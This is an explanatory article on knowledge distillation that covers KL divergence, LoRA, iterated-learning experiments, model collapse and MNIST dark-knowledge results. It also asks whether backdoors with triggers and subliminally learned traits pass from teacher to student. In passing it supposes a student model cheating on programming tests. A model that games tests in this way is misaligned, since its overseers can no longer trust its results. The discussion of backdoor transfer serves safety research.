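# What a student model inherits: distillation as a filter for unwanted capabilities and traits

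## Teachers, students and the places where information is lost

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, trace the classical form of the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Engineers first used it to compress a large network into a small one that costs less to run. It is now also a common way to pass skills such as step-by-step reasoning from one large language model to another, sometimes without the consent of the teacher's owner. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens of text from American models over millions of exchanges, though they call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

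Plain distillation copies none of the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Everything the student gets from the teacher comes through the teacher's outputs. Distillation might therefore leave behind any abilities the teacher does not display and any habits that nobody wanted. Whether it does depends on details of the procedure.

### Text and probabilities

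A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", to take an example from Fang and colleagues, it may produce "Paris" and then a full stop. Before each token the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

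$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

A temperature setting can flatten or sharpen the result by first dividing all the scores by a constant. The model then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Sampled-token distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which raises the student's probability for each token the teacher wrote. Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent after "The capital of France is", and "a" a probability of 4 percent, as in "a city on the Seine", one sampled answer shows only one continuation. Estimating the 4 percent to within about a percentage point would take about 400 sampled answers to the same prompt, while a single set of logits gives it exactly.

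Outsiders often cannot use logit distillation because many closed models do not expose their logits to customers, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. The method also requires the teacher and student to have compatible vocabularies, because it compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition.

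The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher distribution $P$ and a student distribution $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence used here is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's, averaged over tokens drawn from the teacher. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions agree. If there are two possible tokens, and the teacher's probabilities are 90 and 10 percent while the student's are 50 and 50, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. With the roles exchanged it is 0.51. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the version that averages over the teacher's tokens forward KL, and the one that averages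 over the student's tokens reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student that gives almost no probability to a token the teacher does produce, while reverse KL discourages the student from producing tokens the teacher hardly ever does.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that the forward KL between two models' complete answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that the teacher writes. They also show that training on sampled tokens is a random approximation to forward-KL matching, with the one token drawn standing in for the full distribution. Given unlimited text, sampled-token and logit distillation would therefore move the student in the same direction. They differ in practice because text is limited and may never include the teacher's rare behaviors.

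In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the models whose makers have used this method, and DeepSeek-R1 among those that rely on text the teacher wrote.

### Where the student starts

A student's initialization is the set of weights it has before distillation begins. These may be random, or they may come from an unrelated model already trained on a large body of text. They may also be the same weights the teacher started from, in which case the teacher and student have a shared initialization.

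Some developers go further and build the student from parts of the teacher. The French company Mistral did this for the models in *Ministral 3* (2026). Its engineers took a parent model with 24 billion weights, removed whole layers, narrowed the rest, and then trained the smaller network by logit distillation from the parent. They repeated this to get students of 14, 8 and 3 billion weights. A student made this way receives part of the teacher's internal structure directly, in addition to what it learns from the teacher's outputs.

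Experimenters often leave the starting weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The standard technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product of two thin ones:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than $W$. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that training usually begins with $B$ set to zero so that the addition contributes nothing at first. The student therefore starts out behaving exactly like the underlying model. The low rank also restricts how training can change the student, since each matrix can change only along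 a few directions.

### Behaviour, capability and trait

Whether "the teacher's knowledge" passes to the student is an ambiguous question, because at least three different things might pass.

Visible behaviour is what a model does when someone uses it, such as solving an equation or declining to. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in its outputs but regains after little further training. For example, developers might train a model to fail every chemistry question. If a few hundred examples restore its chemistry, when a model that had never learned the subject would need vastly more, the ability was latent. A trait is a lasting tendency in behaviour, such as a preference, a style or a habit of cheating on tests. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in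 Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes the traits at stake as ranging from harmless preferences to safety-relevant behaviour.

Visible behaviour, latent capabilities and traits call for different tests. A student that fails the same chemistry questions as its teacher has copied the teacher's visible behaviour, but we can't tell whether it has a latent capability until somebody tries to retrain it. Someone reading the training text may miss a trait entirely if it shows up only as a slight bias in the choice of ordinary words. Some behaviour is also conditional. A model with a backdoor acts normally unless the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, so prompts without the trigger don't reveal the backdoor.

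### Six places for a bottleneck

A transmission bottleneck is any limit on what passes from teacher to student. The most obvious is the number of examples, which varies widely. In one setting, Yanagisawa and colleagues had a teacher continue 30,000 number sequences and trained the student on 7,500 of the results. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) of NVIDIA trained on 536,258 conversations containing about 906 million token positions.

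Information can also be lost through the choice of training signal. A student can learn from one sampled token at each position, from the teacher's full list of probabilities, or from something in between. Ghita and Desai tested an intermediate option by keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position and rescaling their probabilities. Their main teacher, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, but the top 15 held at least 99 percent of its probability at 93.4 percent of positions. A student trained on about 15 tokens per position scored 0.477 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 0.474 for a student trained on the full vocabulary. However, the first student's disagreement with the teacher's complete distribution grew, so it lost some information that the test didn't detect.

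One visible loss involved the marker that these models produce to close their written reasoning before they answer. In preliminary runs the Qwen3 students often failed to produce it, and Ghita and Desai had to add it to the retained tokens by hand. The explanation offered is that a marker outside the retained set gets no direct supervision. With NVIDIA's Nemotron models, 131 retained tokens were enough, but students trained on 26 or 13 never closed their reasoning properly and so could not be tested. A signal can therefore preserve nearly all of the probability and still drop a small behaviour that everything after it depends on.

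The prompts determine which parts of the teacher's behaviour come up. Backdoors show this most clearly. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which ordinary rare triggers did not transfer when the student's training prompts lacked them. In on-policy distillation, the student's own writing has a similar effect, because the teacher scores only the contexts that the student reaches.

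The next step is to filter the examples. Mistral's engineers removed reasoning text with poor formatting, excessive repetition or unwanted switches of language. Yanagisawa and colleagues removed examples that mentioned the trait under study and, in their mathematics setting, examples with wrong final answers. These filters act on what someone can recognise in a single example, so they miss a tendency spread thinly over all the examples.

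A student's size limits what it can hold, even when the training signal is rich. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Mistral's parent model scored 79.3, and its three successively smaller students scored 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2. On the MATH benchmark, however, the parent scored 55.8 and the smallest student 60.1. This gain should be read with caution because it may partly reflect the texts on which the students trained. Still, the contrast suggests that a small student does not lose all of its teacher's abilities equally.

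A student's starting weights are the least visible limit on what it inherits. Many different settings of the weights can reproduce the same text about equally well, and training tends to settle on one fairly close to where it began. Two students with different starting weights could therefore fit identical data and still differ in everything the data don't determine.

### Rare acts and constant leanings

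A little arithmetic suggests which properties ought to get through. Suppose a teacher writes 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each, a million tokens in all, and suppose that it does something objectionable once in every 100,000 answers. The chance that the behaviour appears in the data even once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5 percent. More than nine times in ten, a student trained on this text has no example to imitate. It would take around 300,000 answers to make the chance of at least one example 95 percent, and a lone example among 300,000 might still make little impression.

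Logits help somewhat, because they carry a small probability of the behaviour even when it doesn't occur. But they give the student only a weak training signal to match that probability. If we treat each answer as a yes-or-no event, and the teacher gives the behaviour a probability of one in 100,000 while the student starts at one in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.000014 nats per answer, or 0.14 nats over the whole set of 10,000. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that no prompt contains, even this weak signal may vanish.

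Now suppose instead that the teacher has a trait that shifts its probabilities at every token, by 0.001 nats relative to the same model without the trait. That is a very small shift. Where two tokens would otherwise be equally likely, it amounts to choosing one of them 52.2 percent of the time. No reader would notice it in an answer of 100 tokens, where it comes to a tenth of a nat. But the divergences add, and over a million tokens they come to

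$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000 \text{ nats}$$

An observer who knew both distributions exactly and started with even odds on which model wrote the text would typically end at odds of about $10^{434}$ to 1 in favour of the right one. Randomly discarding three quarters of the answers would still leave overwhelming evidence, at 250 nats, but would reduce the rare behaviour's chance of appearing from 9.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

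Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that a broad property changes the teacher's distribution in many places, while a sparse conditional one changes it only where the trigger is present. Distillation therefore easily loses rare and conditional behaviour, though faint tendencies can survive if they are constant.

The arithmetic establishes only a possibility, because it measures how well an ideal observer could tell two teachers apart. A real student is a network of limited size that changes by small steps from its starting weights. It might learn a shift in how the teacher writes numbers as a fact about writing numbers, and behave no differently elsewhere. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether a student will inherit a latent capability, which by definition the outputs do not display, though they might carry some trace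 of it. Experiments have to establish whether a property's frequency and breadth in the outputs determine its inheritance, or whether the student's size and starting weights matter as much.

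## Chains of learners: what survives limited data

Linguists studied a version of this question before language models were distilled. A child learns a language from other people's speech, hears only a fraction of what those people could say, and later supplies speech for other children to learn from. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, uses the term iterated learning for any process in which a learner acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. Distillation is iterated learning when each student teaches the next. Studying long chains is useful even if only a single round of distillation matters, because a tendency to lose or alter something may be too weak to detect after one round but obvious after ten.

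The linguists wanted to explain compositionality, the way the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", which does not occur in the books Google has indexed, although anyone who knows the two words understands it. One explanation for compositionality is that natural selection built it into the human brain. Kirby and others suspected that transmission through a bottleneck could account for much of it. A language with an unrelated word for every meaning survives only if each learner hears every word, but a learner can reconstruct a regular language from a sample.

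### Simulated speakers

Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, tested the idea by simulating speakers that did not evolve biologically and got no reward for being understood. Perkins (2021), in *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks*, describes the procedure. Each meaning combined two attributes, such as a colour and a shape, with 5 or 10 possible values each, which gave 25 or 100 meanings. Each meaning started with a random string of letters. A learner received the strings for only some meanings and stored a rule for each string its existing rules did not cover. It then merged rules where it could to get a smaller set that still fitted everything it had heard. For instance, if the strings for several red things began with "q", a merged rule might make "q" the prefix for red. The learner then became the teacher and had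 to produce strings for meanings it had never heard expressed.

Over the generations, a fully compositional language emerged. In one example with 25 meanings, which Perkins reproduces, the first attribute of the meaning determines the beginning of the word ("q", "bgu", "l", "k" or "ixc") and the second determines the ending ("da", "r", "a", "u" or "p"). A learner who knows these ten pieces can produce all 25 words.

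Irregular words could survive too, if they were common. When some meanings came up more often than others and speakers preferred short strings, Kirby found stable irregular forms alongside the regular ones. Smith (2024) likewise uses learning to explain why irregularity is concentrated among frequent items. If each learner hears 50 utterances, a word that makes up a tenth of all speech has a 99.5 percent chance of turning up at least once, while a word that makes up a thousandth has a 4.9 percent chance. English speakers keep saying "went" because they hear it every day. A learner who misses a rare irregular word makes up a regular form, which the next learner then hears. The bottleneck therefore replaces what a learner did not hear with whatever the learner would have guessed.

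Perkins calls the rules for merging complex and hand-crafted, which raises the objection that Kirby may simply have programmed a preference for regularity into the speakers. Kirby's 2017 review addresses this partly by pointing to similar results from simulations with very different learning methods, including neural networks. That does not fully answer the objection, because the methods could all share the same preference.

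### People learning an alien language

Human learners, at least, have preferences that no programmer chose. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked 80 university students to learn an "alien" language with a written word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The words in the first version of the language were random strings of two to four syllables.

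Each student studied 14 of the 27 pictures, seeing each with its word six times. The experimenters then asked the student for the words for all 27, including the 13 the student had not studied. These answers became the language for the next student, with a fresh random choice of 14 pictures. None of the students guessed that they were learning another participant's answers, and many did not notice that the test contained new pictures. As far as they knew, they were copying the language as well as they could. The first experiment had four chains of ten students each.

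In these chains the number of different words fell from 27 to 2, 4, 5 and 4. Copying also became far more accurate. The average mismatch between each student's answers and the previous student's (0 for identical words, 1 for completely different ones) fell by 0.75 from the beginning of the chains to the end. Late in some chains, students gave the same word as their predecessor for every picture, including the 13 they had never studied.

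Having fewer words to remember cannot explain that by itself, but the words also followed a pattern. In one chain, by the eighth generation, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. If a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square had shared a word for no reason, a student would have had to see both to learn what each was called.

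In this design, a pattern is much more likely to be passed on than a single word. A word that belongs to only one picture has a 14 in 27 chance of being in the next student's lessons, and about a 0.14 percent chance of being there for ten students in a row. For a rule that covers all nine pictures with horizontal motion, the chance that 14 random pictures include none of the nine is about 1 in 6,600, so the probability that all ten students see at least one example is 99.8 percent. One example may not be enough to reveal the rule, but a student usually gets four or five.

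The surviving languages were easy to pass on but not much use for telling pictures apart, so Kirby and colleagues added a filter in the second experiment. Whenever one word stood for several of the pictures that a student was about to study, they kept one of those pictures at random and withheld the others. The four new chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 different words. Copying still improved, but less than before, with the average mismatch falling by 0.43. By the ninth generation of one chain, every word except "renana", for a bouncing red circle, had separate parts for colour, shape and motion. Nine such parts are enough to name all 27 pictures unambiguously.

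The students in the two experiments did the same task, and those in the second could not have known about the filter. The experimenters removed only individual ambiguous examples, but this changed the language's grammar over the generations. Similarly, someone who cleans a teacher's outputs before distillation may change more than the examples they remove.

Four chains are a small sample, and those in the second experiment varied a lot. One fell to 10 different words by its third generation, while another had recovered all 27 by its ninth. The students also already spoke a compositional language and might have imposed its structure on the alien language. Kirby and colleagues reply that this cannot fully explain the results, because the same kind of student produced ambiguous words in one experiment and compositional words in the other. They are right, but people might still fall back on a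 familiar kind of grammar once a filter rules out the easier option of merging words.

### Chains that return to the prior

To separate the learner's contribution from the bottleneck's, it helps to have a learner whose preferences are completely explicit. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used one that follows Bayes' rule. Before hearing anything, the learner gives each hypothesis $h$ about the language a prior probability $P(h)$. After hearing data $d$, it gives the hypothesis the posterior probability

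$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The learner then samples one hypothesis from the posterior. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 70 percent, the learner adopts it 70 percent of the time.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as a chain of such learners grows longer, the probability that the last learner speaks a given language approaches the learners' prior probability for that language, regardless of how the chain started.

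Take two languages, A and B, and let every learner have a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner hears one utterance from the learner before, and an utterance matches the speaker's true language 90 percent of the time. After an utterance that sounds like B, the posterior for B is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.692$$

After one that sounds like A, it is $0.02/0.74 \approx 0.027$. A speaker of B produces B-like utterances nine times in ten, so the next learner adopts B with probability

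$$0.9 \times 0.692 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.626$$

By the same reasoning, a learner taught by a speaker of A adopts B with probability 0.094. If $b_n$ is the probability that the learner in generation $n$ speaks B, then

$$b_{n+1} = 0.626\,b_n + 0.094\,(1 - b_n)$$

and for a chain that starts with a speaker of B the solution is

$$b_n \approx 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.532^{\,n}$$

B's probability is 0.63 after one generation and 0.23 after five, and it approaches 0.2. In a chain that starts at A, B's probability rises toward the same limit.

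The reason is fairly simple. Suppose that the teacher's language is itself a random draw from the prior. Then the utterances have just the distribution that the learner expected before hearing any, and averaging the posterior over those utterances gives back the prior:

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

Once a chain has reached the prior, it therefore stays there. A standard theorem about such random processes shows that the chain reaches the prior from any starting point, as long as it can always move from one language to the other. If speakers never made mistakes and no utterance fitted both languages, a chain that started at B would stay at B forever.

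The amount of data affects only the speed. The table gives the probability that a chain that started at B still holds B. The last column is for learners who pick the more probable language instead of sampling.

| Generation | Sampling, one utterance | Sampling, three utterances | Picking the more probable, one utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
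| 3 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A sampling chain with three utterances per generation takes about 22 generations to fall as far as a chain with one utterance falls in five. With ten utterances, a learner taught by a speaker of B fails to adopt B about once in 530 times, and the chain takes about 290 generations to cover half the distance to 0.2.

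For learners who sample, then, how often structured languages appear depends on the prior, not on a data bottleneck. Smith, Kirby and Brighton had argued in *Iterated Learning* that sparse data drive the emergence of structure. Griffiths and Kalish simulated a world of four meanings and four words, in which 4 of the 260 possible languages were compositional and the other 256 were arbitrary. When the learners' prior gave the compositional group half the total probability, those languages appeared about half the time. When it gave them 1 percent, they were correspondingly rare. Varying the number of examples from one to ten did not change these long-run shares.

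### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if the learner always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the example above, a learner with a prior of 0.8 for A who hears a B-like utterance gives B a posterior of 0.69, so it adopts B. The learner therefore copies what it hears. It adopts the wrong language one time in ten, whichever language the teacher speaks, and in the long run the chain spends half its time at each. A prior of 0.6 or 0.89 for A would give the same split.

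At 0.9 this changes abruptly. The posterior for A after a B-like utterance exceeds one half when

$$0.1 \times P(A) > 0.9 \times \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)$$

that is, when $P(A)$ is above 0.9. From then on no single utterance can persuade the learner, and B disappears in one generation, even if the teacher was a faultless speaker of it. Sampling learners with a prior of 0.91 would still speak B 9 percent of the time in the long run.

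Ambiguous data give the favoured language a further advantage. Suppose that A and B agree on what to say in half of all situations. An utterance from one of those situations does not help the learner distinguish A from B, so a learner that picks the more probable language chooses A. Griffiths and Kalish's formula then gives A about 92 percent of the chain's time instead of 50 for any prior probability of A between 0.5 and 0.9, so a slight preference has nearly the same effect as a strong one.

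Kirby reports a similar result from a model built with Dowman and Griffiths, in which languages could be more or less regular. The chains became much more regular than the learners' prior alone would predict, however strong or weak the preference for regularity was. Fewer examples led to more regular languages. Similarly, in Griffiths and Kalish's world of four meanings, learners with a prior of one half for the compositional group never adopted any other kind of language after one or two examples. Arbitrary languages began to appear with three or more. Both sides of the argument over bottlenecks were therefore right about some learners, because the prior alone decides the long-run result if learners sample, but the bottleneck also matters if they pick the most probable hypothesis.

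Griffiths and Kalish point out that one can interpret training a neural network by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, as a form of picking the most probable hypothesis. The correspondence is loose, because nobody can write down the prior of a large language model and training often stops early. Still, it suggests that faint preferences in a student deserve attention, since a chain of learners that pick the most probable hypothesis may turn them into near certainties.

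### Neural networks in place of people

Researchers have also run chains of small neural networks. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) had two networks play a game. The speaker saw an object and sent a message, and the listener used the message to pick the object from several candidates. At the start of every generation, the researchers reset both networks to random weights and trained the new speaker on the old speaker's messages. They measured structure by checking whether similar objects got similar messages. Structure increased over the generations and was lowest in a control run without resets.

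The rise occurred because networks learned structured languages faster than unstructured ones. When a new speaker studied a badly structured language, its messages were at first more structured than its training data, but they lost that advantage as training continued. Ren and colleagues therefore had to stop training after the network had learned from its predecessor but before it reproduced the old language, including its flaws. So a limit on training time can act as a bottleneck even when the learner has access to all the data.

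Perkins's networks did worse. They reached 98 percent accuracy on their lessons before becoming teachers, but small errors gradually erased the differences between words, and after many generations almost every meaning had the same utterance. Perkins then tried the remedy from the human experiments, removing duplicate words before each lesson. On a scale from 0 (all utterances identical) to 1 (all different), the score rose only from 0.024 to 0.039 in one setting and to 0.05 in another. Training each network to recover the meaning from its own utterance finally prevented the collapse, but the gain in structure was modest. That a filter that worked on people did almost nothing for these networks is a reason for caution about applying any of these results to a new kind of learner.

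Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024), in *An iterated learning model of language change*, examined the effect of the bottleneck, the number of examples each generation learns from. With too few examples the language never settled down, and with too many it could remain an arbitrary list of messages. In their model, the suitable number of examples grew in proportion to the number of yes-or-no facts in each meaning, even though each additional fact doubles the number of possible meanings. One would expect this if the learners pick up a rule for each fact instead of memorising whole messages.

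### Rare content in repeated training

AI developers now worry about a less controlled version of the same process, in which text written by models ends up in the training data of later models. Some developers add it deliberately because fresh human text is running short. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as the decline of generative models as more generated data enters their training. Common patterns become more frequent, and the outputs grow more alike. Rare material disappears first, so a model can lose unusual names and sentence patterns while it still handles ordinary text well.

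Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's answers contain a certain unusual phrase, and that the next model trains on 100 of those answers and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is 37 percent, in which case the next model never uses it and no later model can recover it. Otherwise, its frequency moves up or down at random until, many rounds later, every answer contains it or none does. According to Xie and Hu, the simplest loop that runs entirely on generated data puts all the probability on a single outcome in the limit, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original probability.

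A rare phrase or bad habit therefore disappears in 99 chains out of 100 and takes over completely in the other one. Random loss is an unreliable safety measure because it removes good and bad material alike and occasionally makes a bad habit universal. It is also slow when samples are large. With $n$ answers in the sample, the chance that two random answers differ falls by a fraction $1/n$ each round, so it takes about 69 rounds to halve with 100 answers and about 6,900 with 10,000.

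The settings used to generate text can speed this up considerably. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Generating at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 in the model to 81 to 1 in its text. If a student matches that text perfectly and generates at the same temperature, the odds in its own text are 6,561 to 1. In two rounds, the less likely token has dropped from 10 percent to 1.2 and then to 0.015 percent, and a larger sample would not prevent this. Xie and Hu therefore advise against very low temperatures and other settings that cut off unlikely tokens.

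Their main remedy is to keep real human data in every round. Griffiths and Kalish's learners never lose a language for good because their prior keeps reintroducing what the data left out, and a fixed stock of human text does the same for a model that only counts frequencies. It is unclear how much human text is enough. Xie and Hu say in one place that even a small share of generated data can start a collapse, and in another that mixed training stays stable below a limit that depends on the task.

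### What learners favour

All these chains tend towards whatever their learners find easy, which may not be what anyone wants. The students in the first human experiment favoured a language with a handful of words, and in all four chains they eventually stopped distinguishing colours. One student concluded that colour was not important to the aliens. The chains would have lost colour even if it had been the one thing the aliens needed to talk about. Anyone who hopes that repeated distillation will remove a model's bad habits is assuming that students favour good ones.

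The two-language example also works in reverse. Let A be an unwanted habit that students are inclined towards, and B its absence. With the same numbers as before, including the 10 percent of utterances that mislead, a student that gets a single example from a B teacher picks up A with probability 37 percent. Ten informative examples reduce that to 0.2 percent. A distillation set may contain millions of examples, but many of them may have no bearing on the habit. If A and B predict the same outputs on every prompt in the set, the posterior stays equal to the prior however large the set is, and the student keeps whatever inclination it had.

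That inclination can be strong. The simulated speakers and the freshly reset networks began without any language, whereas a pretrained student has already absorbed an enormous amount of text. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior what a learner has picked up from other domains, as well as anything innate. For a pretrained student, most of the prior comes from pretraining. If the distillation data include no situation where cheating would help, such a student might cheat on programming tests even though its teacher never does.

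The convergence theorem also assumes that every learner in the chain has the same prior and knows how likely each language is to produce each utterance. Either assumption can fail when a large teacher trains a small student from a different model family. If every student started from the same pretrained model, the theorem would suggest that a trait trained into the first teacher should gradually fade, as B does in the table. The theorem does not give the rate, and with enough data the fading could be too slow to notice. In subliminal learning, a trait passes to the student through data unrelated to it, so one round can preserve more than the content of the data would suggest.

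Xie and Hu observe that research on subliminal learning has focused on a single round of distillation, and they think it worthwhile to test whether traits persist over several. A single-round experiment could easily miss the difference between students that each keep 99 percent of a trait's strength and students that each keep 90 percent. After ten rounds, 90 percent of the original strength would remain in the first case and only 35 percent in the second.

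## Digit classifiers: what output probabilities carry

A student in logit distillation gets the probabilities of the answers its teacher did not choose as well as the one it did, whereas the people in the language chains got only one word for each picture. Researchers call the information in those probabilities dark knowledge. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good image classifier is very unlikely to label a garbage truck but far less likely still to label a carrot. Such small probabilities reveal a good deal about how the classifier would treat new images.

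Much of the evidence comes from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A typical network takes an image's 784 pixel values, passes them through one or more hidden layers and produces ten logits, one per digit. Random guessing is right about 10 percent of the time. The networks are tiny and train in minutes, so experimenters can repeat a run a hundred times or interfere with a single layer, which is rarely practical with a large language model.

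### Temperature

A well-trained digit classifier is nearly always right and nearly certain, so its dark knowledge consists of very small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, these probabilities might be reversed. The difference shows which 2 looks more like a 3 and which looks more like a 7, but it has little effect on ordinary training because a student that gave zero to both would be off by only about a millionth.

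Their remedy was to raise the temperature $T$, so that the softmax uses $z_i/T$ in place of each logit $z_i$. If we pretend that 2, 3 and 7 are the only digits, the first image gets these probabilities:

| Digit | $T = 1$ | $T = 4$ | $T = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9999% | 96.4% | 53.9% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| 7 | 0.0000001% | 0.5% | 19.1% |

At a temperature of 20, the second image's probabilities would be 19.1 percent for 3 and 27.0 percent for 7, a difference that the student can easily learn. The student divides its own logits by the same temperature during training and returns to $T = 1$ afterwards, so it does not end up less certain than the teacher.

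At very high temperatures the method amounts to matching the logits themselves. With $N$ classes, teacher logits $v_i$ and student logits $z_i$, all shifted to average zero for each image, the training signal on each student logit is approximately

$$\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Distilling at a high temperature treats every logit as equally important, including those of digits to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Hinton and colleagues found that a student with 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, presumably because a student that small can't match every logit and does better to ignore those of the least likely digits.

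The large teacher network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The teacher had learned to tolerate small movements by training on images shifted by up to two pixels. The student gained most of that benefit, even though its own training images contained no shifts.

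### A student that trained without any 3s

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it still recognised about 87 percent of the 3s.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a digit's logit regardless of the image. The student's training images included no 3s, so the teacher's probability for 3 was usually low, and the student learned a low bias. Raising this bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33, cut total errors to 109. Only 14 of these were on 3s, so the student now recognised 98.6 percent of 3s. Errors on the other nine digits rose only from 73 to 95.

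A student trained only on 7s and 8s did worse at first, misclassifying 47.3 percent of the full test set. When Hinton and colleagues lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, the error rate fell to 13.2 percent. Since 7s and 8s make up about a fifth of the test images, the student must have recognised at least 83 percent of the images of the eight digits missing from its training.

This happens because some 8s and 5s look a little like a 3, and the teacher gives those images a slightly higher probability of being a 3. The student can learn from many such cases which shapes raise the probability of a 3. It then receives a real 3, which combines all these shapes.

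Hinton and colleagues chose the corrections that gave the best results on the test images. An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoids this by choosing the correction that makes the student's average probability for 3 equal to the share of 3s in the original training set, about 10.2 percent. In a single run, this raised the student's accuracy on 3s from 91.9 to 97.8 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for the teacher. With either method, the correction adds the same constant for every image, so the student must already have learned to distinguish 3s from other digits.

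Withholding all the 3s did not prevent the student from learning to read them. The part of the ability that was still missing was close to a latent capability in the sense used here, since changing one number restored it. However, the training included an output for 3 and images that partly resembled a 3, so a stricter test would remove both.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, alongside their experiments on language models. They gave a digit classifier a few extra outputs, called auxiliary logits, that don't represent any digit. The teacher trained on real digits using only its ten digit logits, but its auxiliary logits still changed because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match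 the teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise. It could then classify real digits, even though it had received no digit images, labels or digit logits from the teacher, and its own digit logits had never been trained.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary logits. The students averaged 55.3 percent on the test images, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 20 auxiliary logits and a network with one hidden layer, and the student scored 75.2 percent. When the teacher started from different random weights than the student, the student scored 9.5 percent, no better than guessing.

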